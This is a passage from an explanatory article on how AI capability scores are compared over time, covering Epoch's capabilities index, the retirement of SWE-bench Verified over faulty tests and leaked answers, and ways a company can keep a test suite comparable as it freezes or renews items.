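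Here, models with scores on more than one test serve as anchor items. If a model has scores on both an easy maths test and a hard coding test, those scores help show how much harder the coding test is. Epoch can then compare a model that has only a maths score with one that has only a coding score. The comparison is more reliable when many models have scores on both tests.

The Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch AI therefore had to choose reference points for its scale, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150, and gives a rough plan to keep those values as Epoch adds benchmarks.

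Other models' scores can still change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, put it at 166. New data or a new method could produce such a difference. Epoch AI periodically updates the results behind the index, and Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a statistical change intended to improve estimates of uncertainty.

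In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is ten points above Lee's figure for Fable 5.1 and eight above the October figure. To measure the improvement, a reader should take both models' scores from the same edition of the index.

A single scale also hides differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering. If Epoch added several maths benchmarks and no coding ones, Astra's overall score would probably rise relative to Fable's, even though neither model had changed.

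According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its internal version of the index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, to Epoch's public data. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same method.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a developer abandons the old benchmark. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a reported problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and runs hidden software tests on its solution. Many of these tests were faulty, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems and released a selection of 500 in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this selection as a more reliable measure, and developers soon quoted scores on it at almost every major launch.

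The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting these scores. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem didn't mention. Others checked for features that the description left out.

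OpenAI chose those 138 problems because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is still about 82 faulty problems in a benchmark of 500. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models scored just below that.

Models could still pass some faulty problems by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained information about the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording.

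If OpenAI had repaired the faulty problems, scores would have jumped without any model improving, and the leaked answers would have remained. OpenAI instead recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and less severe leaks.

Scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one unless the same models take both, and even then the gap is easy to misread. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, an unsigned blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro with the same harness, and concludes that "half the apparent skill was leakage". Leakage may have inflated the Verified score, but the gap doesn't measure how much, because the two tests contain different problems. The shop's old model fell from 80% to 58% when its test changed, even though nothing had leaked.

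On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the old benchmark "Flawed" but still uses 484 of its 500 problems. Epoch made a major upgrade to its harness for this test in February 2026, so a higher score after that month may be partly due to the harness.

### The added problems of a live product

The shop rents its model, so it can't keep a copy. If the provider announces a retirement date, the shop can run the old model on the revised set before then and save all the replies. A new grader can mark them years later, but the shop can't run the old model on questions written after it is retired.

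A team can link the scores of models tested on different sets through a model tested on both, provided it never changes the model and the test set at the same time. Suppose it runs model A on only the original set, model B on both sets and model C on only the revised set. It can then compare A with B on the original set and B with C on the revised set. If it had replaced A with C on the day it revised the set, it could compare them only on the anchor items, which appear in both sets.

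A model with public weights is a more lasting reference, because the shop can keep its own copy and run it on every revision of the test set. If this unchanged model's score drops, the set has become harder or the shop has changed the harness or grader. The reference model must also be capable enough to pass a fair share of the items, since a model that already fails everything can't score any lower when the items get harder.

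Changes to the grader can look like changes in the model. In the example, the new model passes 90 of 120 items. Suppose the shop introduced a stricter grader on the same day as the new model, and the old grader would have accepted 96 of the replies. The published score would have stayed at 80% with the old grader, but it falls to 75% with the new one. The shop can measure this effect by marking the same replies with both graders. Measuring the effect of a new harness takes more work, because the model has to do the tasks again, as METR's five models did.

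Outsiders can't make any of these checks on a private suite, and even an evaluator with special access may not be able to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

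A company could disclose more about its test series without publishing the items. It could state how many items it added, removed and reworded, and give one unchanged model's score on both versions of the test set. It could also publish a hash of the frozen items so that an auditor could later check that they hadn't changed. The hash wouldn't show whether the items were representative, or whether engineers had adjusted the assistant to pass them.

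### Frozen or renewed?

A frozen test needs no linking, and nobody can change its results by choosing which items to add. The shop can compare this year's assistant with one it retired three years ago, as long as it also keeps the harness and grader fixed. But a frozen test becomes less useful over time because the shop's refund policy may change, customers may start asking about new services, and models may approach the maximum score. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months.

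Renewing the test set can keep it close to what customers now ask and leave room for scores to improve, and the newest items have had less time to leak. However, if the shop keeps replacing items the assistant passes with items it fails, the score can stay near 75% for years while the assistant steadily improves. The score then depends mainly on how aggressively staff replace items.

The shop can freely update the suite it uses for release decisions, but to measure progress it needs some items that stay the same. It could keep a hidden core of items, rerun them at every release, and report their score separately from the score on the changing items. If it pooled the two, the total score would again depend on the share of new items.

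The core can't last forever either. The shop could replace a quarter of it each year, so that consecutive versions share three-quarters of their items. After four years, none of the original items might remain, and comparing scores with the first year's would depend on a chain of year-to-year comparisons. The shop could check that chain for drift with a small sealed set that it opens only every few years, though the set would need enough items to detect a drift that mattered.

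The shop could instead fix the rule for choosing items and let the items change, for example by drawing a random sample of conversations the same way every quarter. Similarly, METR said its revision had highlighted the importance of defining which tasks it wants to measure.

A score from a new sample depends on both the assistant and the questions customers ask, so the shop also needs to run an older version on the same sample. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of a large sample in spring, and an updated version fails 2% of another in autumn. If the spring version fails 3% of the autumn sample, customers have started asking harder questions and the assistant has improved enough to offset this.
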